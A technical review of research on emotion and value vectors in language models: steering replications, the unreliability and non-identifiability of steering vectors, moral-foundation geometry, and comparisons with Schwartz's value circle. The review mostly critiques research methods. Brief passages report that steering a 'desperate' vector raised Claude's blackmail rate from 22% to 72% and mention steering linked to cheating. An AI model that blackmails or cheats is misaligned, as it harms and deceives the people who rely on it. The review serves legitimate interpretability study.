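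Even calling these emotions "functional" may be too strong. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with emotions in animals and people, which reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. It finds that Claude's representations change the output without reorganising the model in this way. The dispute is partly about the word, since both sides accept that the vectors influence behaviour. Similarly, showing that a fairness vector changes decisions does not establish whether fairness is the assistant's own value or one that a prompt has given it.

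Sofroniew and colleagues also can't be sure that each vector captures all of the intended emotion and nothing else, partly because Claude's stories may contain stereotyped versions of emotions. The experiments don't show that these vectors are the main cause of blackmail or cheating, and the team expects many other representations to be involved.

### Replications on open models

Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download, mostly comparing how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, the first principal component of the emotion vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in three other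 models. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) also repeated the steering.

| Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Average Elo change from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | +212 ("blissful"), −303 ("hostile") |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | 0.72 | not tested |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | −4.6 ("content"), +0.7 ("hostile") |

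The figures for Apertus and Gemma 4 come from whichever layer gave the highest correlation, which biases them upward. In Gemma 4, using stories written by Apertus, the correlation peaked at layer 16 and fell to near zero by layer 18. The arrangement is also the least surprising part of the study. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness using only Gemma's fixed token embeddings, before any layer had processed the stories, and Sofroniew and colleagues had expected that a simple embedding model might give similar results.

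The steering result is much more important, and it did not replicate in Llama. Hong found that the vectors predicted Llama's preferences about as well as Claude's ("hostile" had a correlation of −0.71), but only three of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction when added. The correlation was 0.85 in Claude and −0.96 in Llama, so the changes in Llama, though small, closely followed the reverse of the expected pattern.

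Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, because positive emotions raised the scores of helpful activities but lowered those of unsafe ones by more. He attributes the small size of the changes to Llama's weaker preferences, since its Elo scores cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. Neither explanation is sufficient. The narrower range would reduce a change of 212 to about 59, not to 4.6. In his trial run on the same model, with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, all ten of the vectors he checked had the expected sign. Safety training was the same in both runs, so something in the procedure probably matters too. Emotion vectors can be read from the activations of several models, but the evidence that they drive preferences still comes mainly from Claude.

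### Why one vector works on some texts and not others

A vector that works on average can fail on individual texts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced vectors that had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between texts and was often the opposite.

The examples are part of the reason. If one matched pair differs by (1, 2) and another by (1, −2), the average difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a later work with nearly the same title, finds that steering succeeds more often when the differences within pairs point the same way as their average, which a researcher can check before steering.

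Gao and colleagues argue that better examples can't remove all the variation. For any text, there is an ideal shift from its current activation to that of a fluent text that expresses the concept. They picture this shift as the axis of a cylinder, with a general steering vector having one part along the axis and another sideways. Because concepts overlap, the sideways part strengthens or weakens other concepts, which can help or hinder the target concept depending on the direction. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same ideal shift. Knowing the shift is therefore not enough to tell which sideways directions will help.

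They tested this account on 100 concepts. When they shrank the sideways part of a vector in Gemma 2B, the concept took a stronger push to appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. The sideways part therefore makes steering both more effective and more disruptive, so it isn't just noise. They also found that texts needing similar shifts did not start to express the concept at similar strengths (correlation −0.03). This is consistent with the cylinder account, but any other cause of variation between texts would also explain it. Whether or not that account is right, studies should report the share of texts that moved the wrong way as well as the average effect.

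### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, February 2026) challenges the idea that successful steering reveals how a model represents a concept. The argument uses a matrix J, which gives how much each possible next token's score changes in response to a small change in each number in the activation.

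1. Adding a small multiple αv to the activation changes the scores by about αJv.
2. Suppose there is a direction v₀ to which the scores don't react, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does.

The directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 make up the null space of J. In the three-dimensional example at the start, the third number doesn't affect the output, so (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect even though their cosine similarity is only 0.20. Experiments on the output therefore can't determine which is the model's "real" direction for the concept.

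Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They then repeated the steering after adding to each vector a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and had classifiers rate both sets of texts for the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the level under which they counted a difference as negligible.

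They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. Cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave ratings that differed by only 0.19.

### How much the tests prove

The comparison means little unless both vectors changed the trait, because two vectors that do nothing also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering worked and plot the trait ratings at several strengths, but they give no effect size for steered versus unsteered text. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another abstract of the same work, gives the altered vectors' efficacy as 95–100% of the original, but it doesn't give the size of the original effect either.

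If the effects are roughly linear, as the proof assumes, reversing a vector reverses its effect. In the sentiment pair, the second vector has a cosine similarity of −0.54 to the original, so it contains a substantial step backwards along the original. The rest of the second vector would have to more than make up for that step to produce the same effect. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. Steering with the second vector reversed would help to decide between these explanations. If the ratings still didn't change, the pair would be evidence that the steering was weak, not that two different vectors can produce the same change in sentiment.

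The random additions are also a weak test, because they would give the same result whether or not the model has a unique formality direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of the original vectors. If one has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by less than 6 degrees. Even an addition as long as the original should hardly affect one particular trait, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. If formality depended on exactly one direction, a random addition would barely change the projection onto it, and the formality ratings would stay the same.

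The team's measurements of the next-token scores are evidence against a large null space. Adding vectors as long as the original changed these scores 54–105% as much as steering had, even if it did not change the trait ratings.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a random vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the original vector with a random one. A ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, would be expected if the model were equally sensitive in every direction, because replacing a vector with another of the same length at right angles is a change √2 times as large as adding one. Qwen's ratios are close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, mainly because its original vectors changed the scores more than random ones did, which suggests that those vectors were special to some degree.

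Venkatesh and Kurapath's direct estimate of the null space has a different problem. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found between 57 and 139 directions along which these varied appreciably. With one activation per prompt, the activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, so most of a space with thousands of dimensions would look unused in any model. Pushing along a direction may also have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along it, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified the link.

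The proof is sound wherever a null space exists, but its consequences are milder than the title suggests. Among all vectors with the same Jv, the unique shortest one has no component in the null space. A researcher who could calculate J for enough prompts could remove the null-space component from each vector and compare what remains.

A behavioural effect alone doesn't show what a vector represents. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, so the vector affects that behaviour. But a vector for urgency might have done the same, and the tokens that this vector promotes most include both "desperate" and "urgent". Deciding between the two labels requires texts where only one applies, such as one about a surgeon who works fast and calmly (urgency) and another about a debtor with no way out and a year left to pay (desperation). Similarly, a "fairness"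 vector that makes a model divide money equally could represent equality, a wish to avoid arguments or a liking for round numbers. Steering can show that the vector affects the decision, but justifying the label "fairness" requires testing how the vector sorts texts that separate these possibilities.

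## Deciding whether a value is one direction, several or a curved shape

The tests so far apply to one vector at a time. A researcher with vectors for care, fairness and loyalty might also average them and call the result "morality". Whether that makes sense depends on the angles between the vectors. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) distinguishes three ways a family of moral concepts could be arranged.

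| Arrangement | Cosine similarities | What a single "morality" vector would be |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Close to 1 | Almost as good as the separate vectors |
| Isolation | Close to 0 | A mixture of unrelated scales |
| Integration | Positive, but well below 1 | A measure of what the concepts share |

Suppose the loyalty and sanctity vectors are each used to score a text about a betrayed friend and another about a vandalised grave. If the vectors collapse into one direction, they would rank the texts the same way, so having both would add nothing. If they are isolated, a combined "morality" score would be like a person's height added to their income. If they are integrated, the combined score would measure something real but miss what distinguishes betrayal from desecration.

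### Six foundations in small models

Reblitz-Richardson looked for these arrangements in three base models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The concepts tested were the five moral foundations described earlier plus liberty, a later addition to the theory that covers resentment of oppression. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 sentences for each foundation, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe at each layer on 32 of that foundation's pairs and used the probe's weights as the foundation's direction.

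In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26 across the layers where they were most stable. These are the values at layer 7:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
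| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The similarities between the moral directions are all positive but well below 1, which looks like integration, with distinct directions that share a part. Probes trained in the same way on six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average similarity of only 0.013. The moral directions were nearly at right angles in the untrained model, with a similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps and drifted down to 0.29 by step 36,000. So the model acquires the shared part in training, and the sentences and the method don't produce it by themselves.

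The shared part is harder to interpret. The six foundations are related to each other, unlike control concepts such as tense and topic, and six emotions or six sports might share a component too. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and sentiment is the only control concept that involves emotion. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment can't separate moral content from emotional charge. The probes also learned to separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good conduct from bad, so a "morality" vector made from them would probably measure whether a text raises a moral issue.

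The size of the shared part also depends on the method. At the model's first layer, difference in means gave an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with the same neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched set, the similarity was 0.53, higher than for the moral concepts. Contrasting several values with the same neutral texts will therefore produce "integration" whether or not the values have anything in common.

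The evidence against collapse is the low cosine similarities between the six directions. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the directions span five "effective dimensions", the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of their variance, and takes this as ruling out collapse. That count can't rule it out because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six vectors, which removes the shared part however large it is. Six vectors with cosine similarities of 0.95 would also span five dimensions if their small remaining differences were unrelated. Five is the maximum for six vectors after that subtraction, and random vectors reach it too.

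### No sign of two moral families

Moral Foundations Theory counts liberty as individualizing, along with care and fairness, which leaves three binding foundations. In the layer 7 table, the average similarity is almost the same within these groups (0.265) as between them (0.260). Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted split with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three, and it ranked no higher than fourth out of ten at any layer. But with only ten possible splits, even first place would have given a p-value of 0.10, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

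Reblitz-Richardson first defines "integration" as distinct, overlapping directions whose angles reflect known relations from moral psychology. The experiment found the overlap but not those relations, so it supports only the weaker definition in the table of arrangements.

A bigger problem is that the directions depend heavily on the texts used to build them. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt them in OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested, five per foundation. The new directions again had positive similarities to one another, but the care vectors from the two sets of texts had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, and the authority vectors only 0.07. Vectors for different foundations built from the same texts were more alike, averaging about 0.41 by the same method. So far, then, the directions have not proved reproducible. The match may improve with more data, because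 five scenarios per foundation are very few and noise pushes cosine similarities towards zero.

### What an averaged vector would keep

Suppose the figure of 0.26 is right. If six vectors of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of c, the squared length of their average is

(6 + 30c)/36 = (1 + 5c)/6.

If six unit vectors have an average pairwise cosine similarity of c, the squared length of their average is (6 + 30c)/36. The 6 comes from each vector's dot product with itself, and the 30c comes from its dot products with the other five. For c = 0.26, the squared length is 0.38, so the average has a length of 0.62.

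| Average cosine similarity | Length of the average | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right angles) | 0.41 | 17% |
| 0.26 (moral probes) | 0.62 | 38% |
| 0.41 (difference in means) | 0.71 | 51% |
| 0.95 (collapse) | 0.98 | 96% |

The length of the average is also its mean cosine similarity to the six vectors. A single "morality" vector would therefore be about 52 degrees from a typical foundation. It would keep about 38% of the six vectors' squared length and lose the 62% that distinguishes the foundations. With more foundations at the same pairwise similarity, the share kept would fall towards 26%. Such a vector might be good enough for flagging texts that raise moral issues, but not for comparing an act of disloyalty with an act of cruelty.

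### Fourteen larger models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the original five foundations in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used GPT-5-mini to expand the psychologists' scenarios to more than 200 per foundation and had human experts review the results. They also collected 216 scenarios that break a social convention without being immoral. Each of their vectors is the difference in mean activation between one foundation's scenarios and either the social-convention scenarios or another foundation's scenarios.

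Researchers tested vectors for five moral foundations on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, the vectors separated the relevant posts from a non-moral baseline for all 35 combinations of model and foundation, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. Authority was the easiest to detect and loyalty the hardest. Instruction tuning can't have created this separation, since base models already showed it, but tuning did strengthen it for care in Llama 3.1 8B and weaken it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

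Yu and colleagues' results show weaker separation between the foundations than their phrase "highly separable" suggests. They see the separation as support for theories with several basic moral concerns over theories that reduce morality to harm. Across the base models, the median probability that a post about authority scored above a baseline post was 0.61, and for loyalty it was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The team also chose the best layer using the same posts, which inflates the results. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers, on average.

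They then looked in existing sparse autoencoders for the ten dictionary entries closest to each vector. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the entries closest to the care vector included physical suffering and emotional distress, and those closest to the authority vector included government regulation and roles in a hierarchy. Two of the base model's few sanctity entries responded to Christian education for children, so a sanctity vector may partly detect religion.

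In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering also raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The sum of ten dictionary entries had a stronger effect than the full vector in 17 of 20 cases. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the answers, but a general morality vector would also raise care scores. To show that care is separate, a care vector has to raise care scores more than scores for the other foundations.

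### Where the two studies disagree

Yu and colleagues also measured how well the vector for each pair of foundations, such as loyalty minus authority, separated Reddit posts about the two. A small gap between the two sets of posts means the model barely distinguishes the foundations along that vector.

| | Reblitz-Richardson | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | The closest pair at layer 7, but 71 degrees apart | Nearly merged in all 14 models |
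| Sanctity | Grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers | Far from the other four in 12 of 14 models |
| Fairness | Slightly closer to authority than to care at layer 7 | Closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 models |
| Individualizing and binding groups | No sign | Not reproduced |

The agreement on the last two rows is more surprising, since the broad grouping has held up better in questionnaires than the individual foundations have. Yu and colleagues point out that the broad grouping isn't stable across cultures either. They find three clusters instead, with care and sanctity each on their own and fairness grouped with loyalty and authority. They suspect that fairness, loyalty and authority cluster together because training rewards compliance.

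The disagreement about loyalty and authority may come from the measurements. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between posts about loyalty and posts about authority was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. But two directions that are 71 degrees apart can still rank a particular set of posts almost identically, as with honesty vectors. The gap would also be small if a contrast learned from tidy scenarios didn't carry over to Reddit. Applying both measurements to the same model and texts would help settle this. Until then, it makes sense to test separate loyalty and authority vectors on texts where the two values conflict, such as one about a soldier who disobeys an order to save his comrades.

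### Strong and weak forms of the linear hypothesis

Both studies assume that each foundation is a straight line in activation space. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, separate two versions of that assumption. In the strong version, an activation is a sum of a few concept vectors, each multiplied by a positive number:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …

The weak version adds terms that are points on shapes with more than one dimension, such as circles:

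h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …

Days of the week are the standard example of a curved shape. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. If a researcher projects them onto the line through the centre and Monday, then Tuesday and Sunday get the same score. Any other line has a similar problem, so reading the day requires two directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that this is compatible with a linear hypothesis if the claim is about a plane rather than a single direction.

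A value could be represented by a curve if it lies between two vices, as Aristotle thought courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Suppose a model puts cowardly texts at (−1, 0), brave ones at (0, 1) and reckless ones at (1, 0), on a half-circle. Brave minus cowardly is (1, 1). Projected onto this vector, cowardly texts score −0.71, while brave and reckless texts both score 0.71. Tests that only contrast courage with cowardice would not reveal that the vector fails to separate courage from recklessness. Steering with the vector would also go wrong, because adding it to a brave text gives (1, 2), which is off the curve. Mackey and colleagues cite research in which steering along a curved surface changed a model's choices smoothly, while steering off it could destroy the model's fluency.

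Mackey and colleagues also propose a test for curvature. If a concept is a straight line through zero, a small change in its strength moves the activation along the direction it already points in, whereas on a circle around zero, a small change is at right angles to the activation. They estimate which small changes are possible at a given activation and split the activation into the part that lies along those changes (mostly straight) and the rest (mostly curved).

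The first test of splitting activations into straight and curved parts used a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a 53-hour clock, which it did with circles, and to reproduce a short list of numbers. With only the straight part, the network could still copy the list, but its addition fell to chance. The curved part alone preserved addition but made copying worse. In three language models, the straight part alone usually gave readings at least as good as the whole activation, except for arithmetic in two of them.

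This is mildly encouraging for value vectors, but none of the six tasks involved values, and Mackey and colleagues read the activations with a linear tool, which may have missed curved content. A curved concept can also look like several separate ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on the tiny network used 22 of its 28 entries to cover the two circles. If a researcher finds a dozen entries for care, they could be a dozen separate concerns or pieces of one curved concept.

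### Values as regions and as families

A concept could also be a region with several flat boundaries. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute of a concept a direction and a threshold. An object falls under the concept only if it passes every threshold, so a bird has to both have feathers and lay eggs.

For fairness, the attributes might be equal treatment, consistent rules and a hearing for everyone affected. Suppose one trial scores 2 on each attribute and another scores 3, 3 and 0 because nobody heard the defendant. A single direction that weights the attributes equally gives both trials 6. With a threshold of 1 on each attribute, only the first trial counts as fair. If people consider a hearing indispensable, a region defined by such thresholds represents fairness better than an equally weighted sum, which lets high scores on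 the other attributes make up for a missing hearing.

Xiong tested this on words from five domains, using attributes and labels that GPT-4o generated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attribute directions reached F1 scores (which balance misses against false alarms) of 80–83% for animals, plants and food, but only 72% for events and 75% for cognition. Larger models improved most on these two abstract domains. Values such as fairness are also abstract, so results from physical concepts probably overstate how cleanly a model represents values.

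A value can also have subtypes, as fairness includes equality and proportionality. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found the direction for a general concept to be at right angles to the directions that distinguish its subtypes. If fairness follows this pattern, one direction would measure how much a text is about fairness, and another at right angles to it would distinguish equality from proportionality.

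A general fairness vector can be at right angles to the difference between its subtypes simply because it was made by averaging them. If equality is (2, 1) and proportionality is (2, −1), their average is (2, 0) and their difference is (0, 2), which are at right angles. The same happens with any two vectors of equal length, because (a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|² = 0. A researcher should therefore build the general fairness vector from separate texts instead of averaging the two subtypes.

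Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models. For each level, they learned a linear map from a concept to its parent, such as from Tokyo to Japan. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting directions identified the right parent 75% of the time. Steering made the model rank a chosen new parent above the original in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions. Sometimes this also changed higher levels of the hierarchy. When they steered the Israeli city of Tiberias towards Morocco, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

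Reading and steering both worked best when the maps kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, far more than one direction but far fewer than the model's 4,096. Directions learned in one domain could often be used to identify parents in another, but rarely to steer there. Similarly, a "kinds of fairness" structure learned from court cases might be readable in family quarrels without influencing the model's answers about them. Research topics, the most abstract domain, were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 12–19%. Sakata and colleagues studied only concepts with one parent, whereas compassion could belong to both care and benevolence.

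### Which findings depend on the coordinates

Several of these claims depend on angles, which depend on how one measures the space. Yao and colleagues work out which claims remain true when the coordinates change.

| Claim | Survives rotation | Survives uniform scaling | Survives any reversible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of independent directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | Yes | No |
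| Length of a vector | Yes | No | No |

Suppose care is (1, 0) and loyalty is (0, 1), so the two are perfectly isolated. Replacing every activation (x, y) with (x + y, y) loses no information, since subtracting the second number from the first undoes the change. But care is still (1, 0) and loyalty is now (1, 1), so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71 and the two values now count as integrated.

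Cosine similarity can still be meaningful. Mackey and colleagues argue that ordinary lengths and angles have a special status in the residual stream because the model rescales each activation by its length before using it. Yao and colleagues' main examples of meaningless angles involve vectors inside the attention layers, which one can stretch without changing the model's output. But the six-foundation result depends on using ordinary lengths and angles. Under every reversible linear change, the six directions would stay linearly independent, but nothing else in the result would be sure to hold, and random noise would also produce independent directions.

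Doubling the scale of a dimension also doubles the difference in means along it, but halves the weight a probe needs there to give the same score. The difference in means shows how the texts differ, while the probe's weights are used to detect that difference. Reblitz-Richardson's probe and difference-in-means directions for the same moral foundation had cosine similarities of about 0.7. The angle between one researcher's probe and another's difference vector is therefore hard to interpret, even if both are labelled "care".

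### Whether human values need only a few dimensions

If human values varied along only a few dimensions, a handful of vectors might capture most of them, whatever the exact angles between them. The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values must vary this way, because evolution could shape human motivation only through a small number of simple channels in the brain. It adds that human values are inconsistent, as we would expect from such compression, and that without the compression nobody could learn people's values by observing them.

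The second point rests on a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning someone's goals from m demonstrations of their behaviour:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features that the person's values can depend on, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ reflects how far ahead the person plans. With the essay's settings (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps ahead), learning the values requires about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for ten. The essay concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn.

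But the formula only gives a number of demonstrations that is enough. Fewer might also work, so it can't show that values must be simple to be learnable. It also leaves out that people learn about each other's values by asking.

The essay's other evidence is that preferences in language models seem to be concentrated in a few directions. It cites an experiment in which four components, accounting for about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly all of the effect of training a model on human preferences. One commenter adds that a single direction can control whether a model behaves badly across many unrelated tasks.

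Another commenter's reply seems right. A model may well have one direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the information about what elephants are. Similarly, a goodness direction can be a simple switch for a very complicated concept. In response to the argument from evolution, the same commenter says that simple rewards don't guarantee simple values, because what a brain learns also depends on a lifetime of complicated experience.

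A useful test proposed in the essay is to ask people to make many comparisons that involve values and see how few are needed to predict the rest. According to the essay, if there are about ten dimensions, the predictions should improve little after about 150 comparisons. The result would depend on the comparisons chosen, because one dimension would be enough if they were all between pleasant and unpleasant toothbrushes.

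## Comparing the arrangement of value vectors with theories of human values

Moral Foundations Theory sorts the foundations into two groups without specifying how far apart any two of them should be. Schwartz's theory is more specific because it arranges values in a circle, with benevolence next to universalism and tradition opposite self-direction. If value vectors capture what the values mean, the angles between them should follow this order, with small angles between compatible values and large angles between conflicting ones. Abootorabi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this idea in *Steering Geometry* (September 2026).

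### From arguments to a table of angles

Abootorabi and colleagues took nearly all of their 26,428 examples from Touché, a collection of arguments from sources such as religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. Crowdworkers had labelled each argument with the values behind it. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model then wrote a value-neutral answer to the same question, for instance by objecting to the cost.

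1. Take 200 examples for each of 20 values and set a tenth of them aside.
2. Build a vector for each value from the two kinds of answer, for example by difference in means.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting the average of all 20 from each.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 190 numbers.
5. Calculate what the theory predicts for each pair. Twenty values on a circle are 18 degrees apart, so the prediction for two values k steps apart is cos(k × 18°).
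6. Rank the 190 pairs by measured similarity and by predicted similarity, and correlate the two rankings. A result of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Pair | Steps apart | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring and universalism: concern | 1 | cos 18° = 0.95 |
| Achievement and security: societal | 5 | cos 90° = 0 |
| Tradition and self-direction: thought | 10 | cos 180° = −1 |

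People wrote most of the value-expressing answers and a model wrote the neutral ones, so every vector partly separates human from machine writing. Centring the vectors, by subtracting their average from each, removes whatever all 20 share, but it also forces some similarities below zero. If the centred vectors have equal lengths, their average similarity is exactly −1/19, or about −0.05, for any model and any set of texts. A negative similarity therefore means that two values are less alike than a typical pair, not necessarily that they are opposites.

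### Which vectors follow the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven ways of steering, plus the raw activations on value-expressing answers with nothing subtracted.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between sparse autoencoder entries | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
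| Gradual shift guided by a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Three methods that optimise the model's answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The methods in the last row adjust a vector so that the model favours the value-expressing answers, rather than averaging differences between texts. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that such vectors exploit shortcuts. That is plausible, since many different vectors can have the same effect on the output, and the optimisation doesn't favour those that resemble the model's own representation. But an optimised vector could also contain a part that follows the circle, hidden by arbitrary parts that don't affect the output. The near-zero correlations are therefore a good reason not to compare values with optimised vectors, but they don't show that those vectors contain no information about values.

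Abootorabi and colleagues say that the optimised vectors steer about as well as the others. This is roughly true on Qwen, where the optimised vectors raised the share of value-expressing answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the methods based on differences. On Llama, the optimised vectors raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while the three methods that followed the circle best raised it by 17.6 to 19.9.

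The raw activations may be a weaker baseline than they look. On Qwen, values in the same family were more similar than values in opposing groups by an average of 0.39 for difference in means, but only 0.0009 for raw activations. Such a small gap suggests that the raw activations weren't centred and that all their similarities were close to 1. If so, centring them might raise the 0.22.

### Size and instruction tuning

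Within a family, larger models followed the circle more closely. With difference-in-means vectors, the correlation in Qwen3.5 rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 at 9 billion. In Gemma 3 it rose from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion. The family also matters, since Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 0.38, less than the 0.41 of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion.

Small gaps between models probably mean little. Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.37 for difference in means on Llama 3.1 8B when they compare model families, but 0.50 when they compare methods. That gap of 0.13 is larger than the 0.09 gap between Llama's 0.37 and Qwen's 0.46, which they present as progress from an older model to a newer one.

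Instruction tuning roughly halved the correlation for difference in means, from 0.46 to 0.24. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift" and suggest that later training disturbs what the base model had learned. But they compared the base and tuned versions of only one model. Tuning might also add strong new features, such as whether an answer suits an assistant, which would make the value vectors noisier without erasing anything.

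### The moral foundations again

To check a different theory, the team built vectors for six moral foundations from 1,200 examples based on Reddit posts. They subtracted the average similarity between the individualizing and binding groups from the average similarity within them. The result was 0.10 for the difference-in-means vectors on both Qwen and Llama, and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the optimised vectors.

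This is only weak evidence against the two studies that found no sign of these groups. The team used the newer version of the theory, which has two individualizing foundations and four binding ones, so six of the seven within-group pairs are pairs of binding foundations. Six foundations can also be divided into groups of two and four in only 15 ways, so even if the theory's division had the largest gap, that would happen by chance one time in 15.

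### Whether steering one value moves its neighbours

The angles between value vectors matter more if they predict the side effects of steering. Abootorabi and colleagues steered each model towards one value at a time and measured how often it then chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Some vectors are strong and affect every value, and some values are easy to increase, so they subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. They then checked whether the remaining effect was positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposite ones.

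For the methods based on differences, the remaining effect tended to fall with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the optimised vectors, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama. The results for the difference-based methods support the main result with evidence from the model's choices instead of from angles.

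This result doesn't show that steering towards a value suppresses the opposite one, although the team describes it that way. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises universalistic choices by 6 points and power-seeking ones by 2, and the average rise is 4. Subtracting the average gives +2 and −2, even though the model now makes more power-seeking choices than before.

The team also asked what best predicts circle-like side effects. Across seven methods and two models, these side effects correlated at 0.84 with how closely a vector set matched the circle, and at 0.78 with the set's effect on the target value. With only 14 data points, that 0.06 difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was 0.18 on a second measure, which uses Schwartz's groups instead of the full circle.

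### How much a correlation of 0.51 proves

The theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Part of the rest is noise, and part arises because the prediction assumes evenly spaced values.

People's values don't fit the circle perfectly either. *Value Faces* (2026) looked at ratings of the values people showed in conversations. Neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26 and opposing values −0.17, and the rank correlation between similarity and distance on the circle was −0.54. The two results measure different things, but the comparison suggests that 0.51 is respectable and that expecting 1 would be unrealistic.

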